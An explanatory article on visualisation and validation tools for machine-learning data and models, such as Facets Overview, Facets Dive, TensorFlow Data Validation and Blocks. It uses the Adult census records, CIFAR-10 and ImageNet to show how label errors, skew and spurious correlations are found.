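# Visualisation tools for training data and trained models: finding where patterns and errors come from

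## What data, training and predictions can each show

Visualisation tools for machine learning draw a dataset, or the behaviour of a model trained on it, so that people can look for patterns and mistakes. A machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, and there are usually far too many examples to read. Some tools chart only the data. Others plot a trained model's outputs for given inputs, and others trace an output back to particular training examples.

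### Fitting a model to examples

An example is one item in a dataset, such as a person's census record, an image or a document. Its features are its recorded properties, like age or occupation. Its label is the answer the model should learn to predict. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error.

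The measure of the miss is the loss. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, give a common one for yes-or-no labels, log loss:

−(1/n) Σ [ y ln h(x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − h(x)) ]

Here n is the number of examples, y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and h(x) is the probability of "yes" that the model outputs for the features x. For a single example, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is 0.05 if that probability was 95% and 3.0 if it was 5%. A model that outputs 50% for every example has a loss of 0.693.

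The formula uses the recorded label whether or not it is true. Suppose a clerk records a low earner as a high earner. Training moves the parameters slightly towards predicting "high" for similar earners, the average loss falls, and the run finishes normally. A mistake in ordinary code often crashes the program or produces an absurd result, but a model fitted to faulty data still produces plausible numbers.

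The standard check is to fit a model on part of the data, the training set, and measure its performance on a part held back, the test set. A model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on the test set. The check is much weaker at catching faults in the data, because both sets usually come from the same collection. If every office misread the same question on a form, the resulting errors are in both sets, and reproducing them improves the model's test score.

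### The census records

Much of the work on these tools uses one small dataset, *Census Income* (1996), also known as Adult. It comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of datasets, and has 48,842 records of people in the United States, with 14 features each. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Barry Becker extracted the records from 1994 census data, keeping people over 16 with more than $100 of income and some weekly working hours. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used them.

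According to the documentation copied in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, the records were split at random into 32,561 for training and 16,281 for testing. Six features are numerical and eight are categorical. About 7% of the records are missing at least one value, and 23.93% are labelled high-income. A program that predicted low income for everybody would therefore be right 76% of the time, so a high accuracy figure can be less impressive than it looks. The documentation also lists early tests of sixteen algorithms, with error rates from 14% to 21%.

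Here is one record, as it appears in a tutorial for YDF, an open-source library for training decision trees:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 39 |
| Type of employer | State government |
| Survey weight | 77,516 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree |
| Education, as a number | 13 |
| Marital status | Never married |
| Occupation | Administrative or clerical |
| Relationship (role in the household) | Not in a family |
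| Race | White |
| Sex | Male |
| Capital gain | 2,174 |
| Capital loss | 0 |
| Hours worked per week | 40 |
| Native country | United States |
| **Label: income** | **$50,000 or less** |

A record's survey weight is roughly the number of people the record represents. The Census Bureau sets these weights so that the sample matches independent estimates of the civilian population, according to the notes in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*. There is no obvious reason for the weight to be related to anyone's pay.

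The documentation is too thin to establish whether the label records individual or household income. Ding and colleagues treat it as an individual's income. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, say that the data report household income and that this ties married men to the high-income label. A note on a related dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), implies that the original label came from adjusted gross income, a tax figure that covers both spouses when a couple files jointly.

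If the income labels reflect household rather than individual income, the link between marriage and high income is partly a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction in this data but fails where circumstances differ. A model that learned this link would do well on the test set, whose labels have the same problem, but would overestimate married people's earnings when used to estimate individual income.

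### Three questions about one feature

Three questions are easily confused here, and each needs its own evidence. Counting and inspecting the data shows what is in them. Changing an input and observing the output shows what the model does with that input. Finding out which data caused the model's behaviour requires training another model without those data and comparing the two. The sex feature in the census records is an example of how widely the answers to these questions can differ.

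Counting comes first because it needs no model at all. The distribution of a feature is how often each of its values occurs, and about two thirds of the records belong to men. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, report that 31% of the men and 11% of the women carry the high-income label. So sex and income correlate strongly. (Counting catches slips in papers too. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, print almost the same percentages with the groups evidently swapped: their tables name women as the protected group and then give that group 66.9% of the records.)

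Does a model trained on these records use sex? YDF's tutorial on interpreting models fits a small decision tree to 22,792 of them. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, and training picks, one step at a time, the test that best separates the labels. This tree came out with three features and five possible outputs:

| Role in the household | Further tests | Estimated chance of earning over $50,000 |
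|---|---|---|
| Husband or wife | Bachelor's degree or higher | 73% |
| Husband or wife | Less education, capital gain of at least 5,096 | 97% |
| Husband or wife | Less education, smaller capital gain | 30% |
| Anyone else | Capital gain of at least 7,074 | 96% |
| Anyone else | Smaller capital gain | 5% |

The tree outputs 5% for the clerk in the record above because he is not in a family and his capital gain is small. Changing his sex to female leaves the output at 5%, because no test in the tree involves sex. Changing his role in the household to "husband" raises it to 73%. The tree puts husbands and wives in the same group, which fits the household-income reading of the label but does not prove it.

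A tree that doesn't use sex as a feature can still give men and women very different results. In the tutorial's training records, husbands are about 61% of the men. Judging by the number of married people, wives are at most about a sixth of the women. Most men therefore land in the upper part of the table and most women at the bottom. More generally, Chen and colleagues say that removing a protected feature such as sex tends to leave a similar level of unfairness, because other features contain much of the same information.

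The answer also applies only to one model, not to the dataset. The same tutorial trains a larger model of 163 trees on the same records, and 41 of its roughly 4,300 tests do involve sex. More surprisingly, 515 involve the survey weight, more than any other feature except occupation, although those tests contribute little to the fit. The model was 86.9% accurate on 2,259 records held out from training, but you can't tell from that figure that it uses the weight. Household role contributes the most to the fit. There is a similar result in the documentation for SHAP, a library that divides a model's output among its features. In its example *Census income classification with XGBoost*, household role (the "relationship" feature) has more total effect than capital gain.

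Overall scores also hide differences between groups. A slice is a subset of examples that share some property, such as all women over 60. Chung and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees on the census records. Its log loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the 400 or so people with doctorates. The model could have done better on women without having learned more about them, because fewer women had high incomes. Ding and colleagues report that in 1994, $50,000 stood at the 76th percentile of individual income overall and at the 89th among women, so "no" is nearly always the right answer for a woman. A standard logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, was 85% accurate on everyone and 92.7% accurate on women.

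### Finding out what caused the behaviour

None of this shows how the sex column affected training. Deleting it would not change the small tree, because the training procedure never chose that column at any step. But a feature can affect training without being an input to the finished model. Lipton and colleagues studied methods that deliberately use sex during training to even out the results for men and women, but produce a model that never receives it as an input.

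Researchers simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary model trained on these data used experience. When the researchers added a requirement that men and women be hired at similar rates, the new model nearly met it by favouring long hair. It turned down several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience. Sex is not an input to the model, so nobody could discover its role by changing that input. Comparing the two models shows that sex affected how the model learned to use hair length.

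The applicants were invented, and hair length is a convenient proxy for the protected feature. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) reports strong evidence that deep neural networks do something similar when training pushes them towards equal rates of positive predictions. Their last layer separated people by the protected feature even when the networks did not receive it as input. The same comparison is possible on the census records. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes an income model trained twice, once with a procedure that uses sex to even out error rates and once without it, and compares the errors for men and women.

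Pradhan and colleagues apply the comparison to the training records. They choose a measure of bias, such as the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be high earners. They define the responsibility of a group of records as the fraction of that bias that disappears when they train the model without that group. If the gap fell from 20 percentage points to 15, the group's responsibility would be a quarter. In the census data, one group they single out is married men who work for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. They argue that an analysis of features might attribute a woman's low prediction to her sex and unmarried status without showing the developer which records led the model to use those features.

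*Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) combines the two kinds of evidence. It ranks features by importance in a model trained on all the data, removes a group of records, and ranks the features again. If a feature such as sex drops in the ranking, the removed records had helped make the model depend on it.

A high responsibility score does not prove that the records are wrong, because deleting accurate records of well-paid men could also narrow the gap. Whether to delete them is a separate decision. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate group needs its own training run. Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how a model's output would change if given examples were removed or reweighted, and these methods mostly try to avoid the repeated training.

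### PAIR's case for debugging data

In July 2017 Google announced its People + AI Research initiative (PAIR), which studies how people interact with AI systems. Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, wrote that machine learning differs from traditional software engineering in its stronger need to debug "not just code, but data too". They argued that training data are a key ingredient of these systems and often a source of confusion. A week later Wexler (2017), in *Facets*, wrote that a dataset can have hundreds of millions of examples, each with hundreds or thousands of features, which makes it nearly impossible to grasp intuitively.

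In her later lecture slides, *Data Visualization for Machine Learning*, Viégas advises people to debug their data before their model. The doubt over the census label is a good reason to follow that order. If "income" did mean a couple's income, testing on the 16,281 held-back records would not reveal it, because their labels would have the same meaning. PAIR released two data-debugging tools with its announcement: Facets Overview, which charts the distribution of each feature, and Facets Dive, which lays out the individual examples for inspection.

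## Facets Overview and automated data checks, 2017 to 2019

Facets Overview turns a dataset into a table with one row per feature. It needs no trained model, so it can only help show what the data contain. PAIR says the tool should help uncover unexpected values, features missing from many examples, and differences between datasets that ought to be alike, such as a training set and a test set.

### What Overview computes

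Facets Overview works in two steps. A program computes summary statistics for each feature in the data, and then the browser draws tables from those statistics. The Python program for the first step only works on datasets that fit into one computer's memory, according to *facets-overview*, the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

Overview puts numeric and categorical features in separate tables. For a numeric feature such as age, it gives the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation (how widely the values spread) and percentage of zeros. For a categorical feature such as occupation, it gives the number of different values, the most frequent value and the average length of the text.

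Each row also has a chart of the feature's distribution. For numeric features, this is normally a histogram showing the number of examples in each of ten equal-width ranges. The user can switch to deciles, the values that cut the sorted data into ten equal parts. Categorical features with up to 20 different values get one column per value.

For features with more than 20 distinct values, Overview draws a cumulative curve instead. It orders the values from most to least frequent, and the height of the curve at each point is the share of the data covered so far. *Features Overview*, PAIR's guide to the same tables inside the What-If Tool (a later program for querying trained models), explains that a steep start means a few values make up most of the data, and a straight diagonal means no value occurs twice. The census records have about 40 native countries, but roughly nine in ten people come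 from the United States, so the curve for that feature starts near 90% and is almost flat from there.

Some datasets have features with more than one value per example. The PyPI page illustrates this with an address feature that lists every known address of a person. For such features, Overview can also chart how many values each example has, which would show if a batch of people had empty lists.

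Overview can weight the statistics if the dataset has a column of weights, such as the survey weight in the census records. Weighted charts would estimate the make-up of the population in 1994, while unweighted ones describe the people in the sample.

Figures that may point to a problem appear in bold red. They include a high share of missing values or zeros and, when there are several datasets, a large difference between them. The documentation does not give the cut-offs, so you can't tell how close an unmarked figure came to being red.

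To compare datasets, Overview puts their statistics side by side and draws their distributions in different colours on one chart. A checkbox changes the counts to percentages. In the census records, the training set is twice the size of the test set, so with counts the training bars would be about twice as tall even if the distributions were identical.

### How the sort orders work

A dataset with hundreds of features produces hundreds of rows, and few people will read them all. Which features come first therefore decides much of what a user finds. PyPI names a measure for each sort order:

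| Sort order | What determines the ranking | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Feature order | Position in the dataset | A known feature |
| Alphabetical | Name | A known feature |
| Non-uniformity | Entropy of the distribution | Lopsided features and outliers |
| Amount missing or zero | Number of values that are missing or 0 | Features that nobody filled in |
| Distribution distance | Chi-squared test on the shapes of the distributions | Features that differ between datasets |

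Entropy measures how evenly the examples are spread over the possible values. If pᵢ is the share of examples with value i, or in bucket i, the usual formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature spread evenly over ten buckets has an entropy of 3.32 bits. If 91% of the examples are in one bucket and 1% in each of the other nine, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and the feature moves towards the top of the list.

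The documentation mentions entropy but doesn't give the exact calculation, which could affect how Overview ranks features by uniformity. A feature with two values can't have an entropy above 1 bit, however evenly they are split. Unless Overview corrects for this, it would rank a sex feature with equal numbers of men and women as less uniform than an occupation feature with ten values and an entropy of 1.5 bits, even though the occupations are far from evenly spread. For distribution distance, the documentation mentions the chi-squared test but doesn't explain how the program groups numeric values before comparing them.

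### Capital gains and a stray full stop

Wexler used the census data to demonstrate Overview in 2017. Overview sorted the numeric features by non-uniformity and showed high percentages of zeros in red. Capital gain, the profit a person made by selling assets such as shares or property, is zero in about 90% of the census records, and its largest value is 99,999.

The zeros are probably not errors, since most people don't sell assets at a profit in a given year. But a question the interviewer skipped could also appear as a zero, and no chart of this column would show the difference. A red figure is therefore a reason to find out how the data was collected.

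The default histogram also hides two useful dividing lines, the gains of 5,096 and 7,074 at which the small decision tree in the previous section split people. Values run from 0 to 99,999, so each of the ten buckets is about 10,000 wide. Both thresholds fall inside the first bucket, a single tall bar that contains all the zeros, the clerk's gain of 2,174, and every other gain below 10,000. Switching to deciles doesn't help much, because nearly all of them are zero.

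A small bar at the other end of the chart shows the largest gains. Overview's optional logarithmic vertical axis makes such bars easier to see. The value 99,999 looks more like an upper limit or a code than the exact profit of several people, and someone who notices it can check the survey's documentation.

The income labels are inconsistent between the training and test files. The training file uses "<=50K" and ">50K", while the test file uses "<=50K." and ">50K.", with a full stop at the end. A person would probably read these as the same two labels, but a program that compares text treats them as four different values.

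When Wexler sorted the categorical features by distribution distance, the mismatch appeared at the top of the list. The training and test bars stood at different positions on the chart, and the column for the most frequent value had a full stop in one row but not the other. He noted that the mismatch would prevent a correct evaluation of a model trained and tested on these files.

The damage depends on the evaluation code. If the code checks whether the predicted text equals the recorded text, no prediction ever matches and the accuracy is 0%, which is easy to notice. But programmers often convert labels to numbers first, with a rule such as "1 if the label is '>50K', otherwise 0". This turns all 16,281 test labels into 0, including those of the high earners. A model that predicted high income for a fifth of the people would then score 80%, which would not look suspicious because it is in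 the range of the early results on this dataset. A model that predicted low income for everybody would score 100%.

### Turning inspection into alerts

Somebody has to open Overview and inspect the data. That is reasonable for the census files, which don't change, but many companies train new models every day on data that nobody has looked at. TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), a Google library, automates part of the inspection. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system behind it. TFDV computes the same kind of statistics as Overview and uses Overview to display them, but it also compares them with a written set of expectations and reports any discrepancy.

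Those expectations form the schema, which can specify each feature's type, whether it must be present, what share of examples must have it, how many values each example may have, and which values are allowed. Writing a schema by hand is tedious for a dataset with hundreds of features, so TFDV drafts one from the statistics of an existing dataset. TensorFlow's guide to the library strongly advises users to review the draft, because TFDV may miss things that people know about the data.

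In the guide's example, the schema lists the known values of a feature called "payment_type". A later dataset has the value "Prcard" in less than 1% of the examples, and TFDV reports that this value is missing from the schema. If "Prcard" is a legitimate new payment type, the user adds it to the list. If it is a mistake, the user should fix the data before training.

The same check would catch the stray full stops. A schema drafted from the census training file would allow two income labels, and both labels in the test file would violate it. But if someone had merged the two files before drafting the schema, it could have allowed all four. If a fault is already in the data when TFDV drafts the schema, the schema can end up allowing it.

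Some differences between datasets are deliberate. Training examples need labels, for instance, but live requests don't have them because the answer isn't known yet. To stop TFDV from reporting the label as missing from every request, the user defines separate environments for training and serving (using the model on live requests) and excludes the label from the serving environment.

An anomaly report covers a whole dataset, so the next step is to find which examples caused the anomaly. TFDV can also check each example separately, collect those with a given anomaly, and compute statistics for that group. If all the "Prcard" payments came from one city, the group's statistics would show this.

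Breck and colleagues also use the schema to test the training program. They generate artificial examples that fit the schema and run the program on them. Suppose the program takes the logarithm of a feature, which only works for positive numbers, but the schema allows any number. Eventually an artificial example will contain zero or a negative value and make the program fail, revealing the problem before real data trigger it. The fix might be a stricter schema or a program that handles such values.

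### A permitted value that was wrong

Breck and colleagues illustrate the need for such checks with an outage. A service logs the requests its model receives, adds the correct answers once they are known, and trains the next day's model on the result. An engineer reorganises some of the code that handles live requests and introduces a bug that sets one whole-number feature to −1 for some requests.

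Nothing crashes when the model receives −1. It keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate for that slice. The logged requests then become training data for the next model, and −1 is a permitted value there too. The fault can continue until someone looks at that feature.

Overview's sort by missing and zero values wouldn't reveal this bug, because −1 is neither. A schema that only requires a whole number would also accept −1. The engineers could forbid negative values if they knew that the feature should never be negative, but programmers sometimes use −1 on purpose to mean "unknown", and then the only problem is that −1 appears too often.

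Comparing datasets is more likely to reveal the fault. On the first day, the live requests have more −1s than the training data, and a check for differences between them could catch this. But once the service trains on the faulty requests, both datasets contain the extra −1s and the difference shrinks. Similarly, comparing successive days of training data can detect the day the fault started, but afterwards each day resembles the one before.

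### Comparing training data with live data

TensorFlow (2018) defines training-serving skew as a difference in feature values or distributions between a model's training data and the data the serving system receives. Breck and colleagues distinguish several ways it can arise.

The same example can have different feature values in training and in use. An advertising system might record how many clicks an advertisement has had. If the training program looks up that number a week after the model made its prediction, it gets a higher count that includes the week's new clicks. Breck and colleagues detect this by matching each training example with the corresponding live request and comparing the values. Comparing separate histograms of the training and live values would be less reliable, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

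In other cases each value is correct, but the mix of examples differs between the training data and the live data. According to TensorFlow, two common causes are developers training on another source because they had too little of the right data at the start, and a faulty sampling procedure that selects only some of the live data for training. A recommendation system can also create skew itself. It may score a hundred videos but show only ten, and only those ten can receive clicks and become labelled training examples. The next model then learns from the kind of videos that the last one ranked highly, but has to score the rest too.

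To raise an alert, the program needs a measure of how large a difference is and a threshold for that measure. Breck and colleagues tried several measures. Product teams found some common ones, such as Kullback-Leibler divergence, hard to interpret, so they didn't know where to set the threshold. The chi-squared test has a standard threshold but was too sensitive for large datasets.

The test compares the observed count Oᵢ of each value with the count Eᵢ that one would expect if nothing had changed:

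χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Suppose 76% of people in earlier data had the label "low income", and 77% of people in a new batch of a million have it. The expected counts are 760,000 with the label and 240,000 without, and the observed counts are 770,000 and 230,000. The chi-squared statistic is 10,000²/760,000 + 10,000²/240,000, or about 548. With two possible values and the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as significant when the statistic is above 3.84. The result is more than 140 times that threshold, even though the change is unlikely to matter to most models.

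The statistic grows in proportion to the number of examples. The same shift from 76% to 77% gives 0.55 in a batch of 1,000, well below the threshold of 3.84, and reaches that threshold at about 7,000. The test is working correctly in each case. It checks whether chance alone could plausibly explain the difference, and in a million examples chance can explain only very small differences. But a team that runs a live service wants to know if the difference is large enough to do harm, and with daily batches of a million examples it would get alerts all the time.

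Breck and colleagues chose a simpler measure for categorical features, the L-infinity distance. It is the largest change in the share of any single value:

d(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance for the shift from 76% to 77% is 0.01 whether the batch has a thousand examples or a million. A team can set the threshold by deciding how many percentage points of change it will accept. In TensorFlow's guide, the threshold is 0.01 and the distance for "payment_type" is 0.0436. The alert shows that "Cash" is the value with the largest change, so the user knows that the share of cash payments differs by about 4.4 percentage points.

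This measure also has weaknesses. It ignores sample size, so small batches can trigger an alert by chance. If the true share is 76%, the share in a random batch of 100 examples will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, four times the threshold in the guide. The measure can also miss a large change that is spread over many values. If a feature has 100 values, and half of them each gain 0.5 percentage points while the other half each lose as much, a quarter of the data has moved from one value to another, but the distance is 0.005 and there is no alert. A value that used to make up 0.5% of the data can also disappear without reaching the threshold.

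Numeric features need a different measure, because an exact number such as 189.37 may occur only once. TFDV puts the numbers into buckets and estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It takes the average M of the two distributions P and Q and measures how far each is from that average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no values in common. It uses all the buckets, but a threshold such as 0.05 has no everyday meaning, unlike a threshold of five percentage points.

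Overview still uses the chi-squared test to rank features by distribution distance. The test's sensitivity does less harm there because the ranking only determines which features are listed first, and a person then looks at the charts and judges whether the differences matter.

### Results at Google

By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the system to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day, according to Breck and colleagues. Their clearest example is a model that recommends apps on the main page of Google Play, the company's app store.

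The checks showed that a few features were always present in the training data and always missing from the logs of live requests. The model had learned to use information it didn't receive in live use. The team corrected this and compared the corrected version with the old one on live users. The rate at which people installed apps from the main page rose by 2%.

This is good evidence that the alerts can find faults worth fixing. Ordinary testing would have missed this one, because a test set taken from the training data would have contained the features. The case doesn't show how often the alerts are useful or how many faults the checks miss, and it is Google's account of its own system.

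### What one-feature summaries miss

These summaries can miss errors that make a dataset useless for training. Shuffling the income column of the census training file, for example, would give each person the label of somebody else chosen at random. The file would still have 76% low earners and 24% high earners. Overview would draw the same tables, every distance between the old and new files would be zero, and the new file would pass every schema check that the original passed. But the labels would have nothing to do with the people, so a model couldn't learn anything useful from them.

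Smaller errors can cancel out in the same way. If clerks wrongly mark 1,000 low earners as high and 1,000 high earners as low, the totals don't change. Even when the errors don't cancel, a wrong label is usually a permitted value, so finding it requires other evidence, such as a model's predictions. Overview and TFDV also couldn't settle whose income the label records.

The same problem occurs with combinations of features. Shuffling the sex column instead would create thousands of female husbands and male wives. Each value would still be valid and as common as before, and only a chart of sex against household role would reveal the fault. The 14 census features form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, and a dataset with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, so checking combinations by eye soon becomes impractical.

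Errors in small slices are hard to detect because the rest of the data dilutes them. Suppose the −1 bug affects 2% of requests, and the feature previously had no −1s and an average of 40. The average falls only to 39.2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.01 if −1 has its own bucket, and could be close to zero if −1 shares a bucket with common values. Within the affected slice, every value is −1, so the divergence is 1, the maximum.

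TFDV can compute statistics separately for each slice of the data, such as each country or each combination of country and state. This would make the bug obvious if it affected one country. But the user has to choose the features that define the slices, and the engineer in the example had no reason to suspect a problem. Later methods search for failing slices and wrong labels automatically.

### The project since 2023

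Google no longer maintains Facets as a separate project. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its repository on the hosting site GitHub as archived, meaning it is read-only. The last code change was on 24 May 2023, and 82 issues were still open. The code is still free to use, but according to its instructions, the visualisations work only in the Chrome browser, and using them in a notebook (a document that mixes code and its results) requires an extra script to replace an old web feature.

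Other software had taken over parts of the work before then. The camera company GoPro wrote a version that computes the statistics across many computers, which removes the Python program's memory limit. According to that version's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Google had stopped actively developing Facets and had built Overview into TFDV and the What-If Tool.

TFDV is still available, but it too is now mainly in maintenance. In March 2026, Google announced that it would limit work on TFDV and several related libraries to security and bug fixes, compatibility updates, and critical fixes from outside contributors. Kuppala and Witcher (2026), in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, recommend other Google and open-source libraries for new work on generative AI. TFDV's latest release as of March 2026 was version 1.17.0, from June 2025, according to piwheels' *tensorflow-data-validation*.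 A smaller library that defines the formats for schemas and statistics had a new release in June 2026, according to piwheels' *tensorflow-metadata*.

Those formats and measures have lasted better than the original program. Google Cloud's service for monitoring features uses the L-infinity distance for categorical features and the Jensen-Shannon divergence for numeric ones, as TFDV does. The service compares current statistics with a baseline and records whether the difference exceeds the user's threshold.

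BigQuery, Google's database service, can now compute the statistics where the data are stored. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_DESCRIBE function* documents a database command that returns them in the format that Overview reads. The command's histograms have ten buckets by default, like Overview's, but users can ask for up to 1,000. With 1,000 buckets, each one for capital gain would be about 100 wide, narrow enough to separate the clerk's 2,174 from the zeros and to show how values are distributed around the tree's thresholds of 5,096 and 7,074.

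## Facets Dive and the search for unexpected patterns, 2017 to 2018

Facets Dive draws each example as a separate item and lets the user arrange, colour and group the items by any feature. This can show combinations of features, which Overview's one-feature charts leave out. Dive needs only a table of data, but if a column contains a model's predictions, it can also show where the model goes wrong.

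An item is normally a coloured dot, but it can be a picture if the examples have images. Clicking an item opens the full record. The main operation is faceting, which sorts the items into columns or rows, one for each value of a feature or each range of values. A user can facet by one feature horizontally and by another vertically, and an animation moves the items to their new places.

Dive had forerunners at Microsoft. Pivot, an experimental program from 2009, showed collections of pictures that regrouped as the user sorted and filtered them. ModelTracker showed the individual examples behind a machine-learning model. Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) argue in *ModelTracker* that developers usually have to stop building a model to analyse its errors, and that this discourages an informed approach. Their tool combines the information from many standard statistics and charts in one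 display, where developers can open each error directly.

People building real models used ModelTracker often over six months, at every stage of their work. In a controlled experiment on debugging, participants preferred it to traditional tools, and their models performed no worse. These results are good evidence that developers like to see individual examples, but not that seeing them leads to better models.

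### A session with the census records

In Google's demonstration of Dive, Wexler loads all 16,281 records of the census test set. The user colours the dots by household role, splits them into columns by age, and splits the columns into rows by marital status. This takes three menu choices, and the user doesn't need a question in mind.

After the first step, the screen shows dots in six colours, all mixed together. Once they are split by age, the largest group in the youngest column is people recorded as somebody's "own child", and in middle age it is husbands. After the split by marital status, most of the "own child" dots are in the row for people who have never married, and all the husbands and wives are in the rows for married people.

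The picture shows that household role and marital status contain much of the same information, which the user had not set out to check. This overlap matters for interpreting a model. The small decision tree described earlier tested household role but not marital status, yet marriage could still have affected its output through household role.

Some combinations look contradictory. The row for married people with an absent spouse includes people whose household role is "unmarried", probably because the role describes who lives in the home, regardless of the person's legal status.

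The same method can isolate single records. The census training file lists one husband as female and two wives as male, among more than 13,000 husbands and about 1,570 wives. Faceting by sex in one direction and household role in the other would put these three records in two nearly empty cells. They probably contain recording errors, although the file doesn't show whether the sex or the role is wrong.

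### The frog labelled as a cat

The best-known discovery made with Dive came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and lorries. Wexler's team added a model's predictions to the data and faceted the images by their given label in one direction and by prediction in the other, producing a grid called a confusion matrix. Correct predictions are on the diagonal, and every other cell contains one kind of mistake.

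Dive fills each cell of a confusion matrix with the images themselves instead of the usual number, so the user can look at the mistakes as well as count them. The model had predicted "frog" for a small percentage of the images labelled "cat". When the team zoomed in on that cell, they found that one of the images plainly showed a frog and had been mislabelled.

The label on this image was wrong, so an accuracy score would count the model's correct prediction as an error. Browsing the 6,000 images labelled "cat" could also have found the mistake, but using the predictions makes the search much shorter. If a model were 90% accurate on 10,000 images, its 1,000 errors would be spread over 90 cells, averaging about 11 images each.

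This works only when the model's prediction differs from the wrong label. A model can memorise its training examples, including the mislabelled ones, in which case the frog would appear in the cell for correctly predicted cats. The user also has to inspect the right cell, and finding one wrong label doesn't show how many remain. Later methods rank likely label errors automatically.

An item off the diagonal can also result from a problem with the classes. In *Data analysis in Python*, Pomikálek used Dive to examine how a model sorted messages from 20 online discussion groups by topic. He opened messages from the car group that the model had assigned to the "for sale" group and found that the model's labels were essentially correct. Some messages clearly belonged to more than one category, although the task allowed only one.

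Pomikálek also found that Dive's default settings could mislead users. Dive displayed only the eight most common labels in each direction and grouped the other 12 under "other". The most common predictions were not the same as the most common true labels, so the rows and columns didn't line up. Someone who assumed that the diagonal contained the correct predictions would have misread the grid. Moving a slider shows all the labels, but the matrix may then be too big for the screen.

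### Sketches of faces

Another of Wexler's examples comes from *Quick, Draw!*, a Google game in which a player sketches a named object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Dive shows hundreds of players' drawings of faces, positioned by the number of strokes and the number of points recorded along them. Each drawing is red or blue depending on whether the network recognised it as a face. A user who notices a cluster of unrecognised drawings can zoom in to see what they have in common.

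A round of the game ends as soon as the network recognises the drawing, or after 20 seconds, so failed drawings could have more strokes simply because their players had longer to draw. Such a chart can't show whether extra strokes confuse the network. Testing that would require adding strokes to a drawing, or removing them, and running the network again. Google later built Dive into the What-If Tool, which makes this kind of experiment possible for many models.

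### Reordering a matrix of a thousand classes

Dive's grid of pictures suits ten or twenty classes. The yearly competition based on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, had 1,000 classes, so its confusion matrix has a million cells. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) describes Blocks, a program built to make such a matrix readable. The team used it on the competition's 50,000 validation images, which the networks had not trained on. Each image is counted in only one cell, so at least 95% of the cells are empty.

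The order of the classes determines whether any pattern is visible. In alphabetical order, confusions between similar animals would be scattered across the grid. Blocks places similar classes next to each other, using the same order for rows and columns so that correct predictions stay on the diagonal. It hides the diagonal, because correct predictions would obscure the errors, and can use a logarithmic colour scale to make rare confusions easier to see.

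With the classes in this order, more than 98% of the errors fell into two large blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the two blocks were equal in size and the errors fell at random, only half of them would land there. Each block contained smaller blocks for groups such as dogs.

The cells outside the blocks were the most useful for finding faults in the data, because they represent confusions between classes that should have little in common. Alsallakh and colleagues removed all cells with fewer than ten images and examined the rest. Each class has 50 validation images, so each remaining cell represented the same mistake on at least a fifth of a class's images.

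Many of these confusions came from the list of classes:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Two classes mean the same thing | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses, dark glasses" |
| One class is a kind of the other | Bolete and mushroom |
| One class is a part of the other | Wing and airplane |
| The meanings overlap | Bookstore and library |
| One class is abstract | Groom, often confused with suit |

Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that these problems affect about 5% of the classes. The matrix came from validation images, but the 1.2 million training images have the same classes, so the network trained on pictures of sunglasses with two different labels. No improvement to the network can fix this, because the pictures don't contain the information needed to choose between the labels.

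They think the faults went largely unnoticed because researchers compared networks by top-5 error, which counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the network's five best guesses. A network that lists both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" is therefore correct whichever of the two is the label. Under top-1 error, which uses only the best guess, picking the wrong duplicate counts as a mistake.

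Blocks also revealed wrong labels on individual images, such as a lion labelled as a monkey. The researchers found these by looking for errors in which the network gave a very high probability to its own answer and a very low one to the recorded label. Sorting errors by confidence doesn't depend on reordering the matrix to reveal a pattern, so it can find a fault that occurs only once.

In another test, they converted the validation images to greyscale and classified them again. Performance fell by 84 percentage points for lifeboats and 58 for tennis balls, but hardly changed for most artefacts. Lifeboats and tennis balls nearly always had a particular colour in the training images, and the network had come to rely on it. None of these images was mislabelled, and the suggested remedy was to add greyscale copies or more varied examples.

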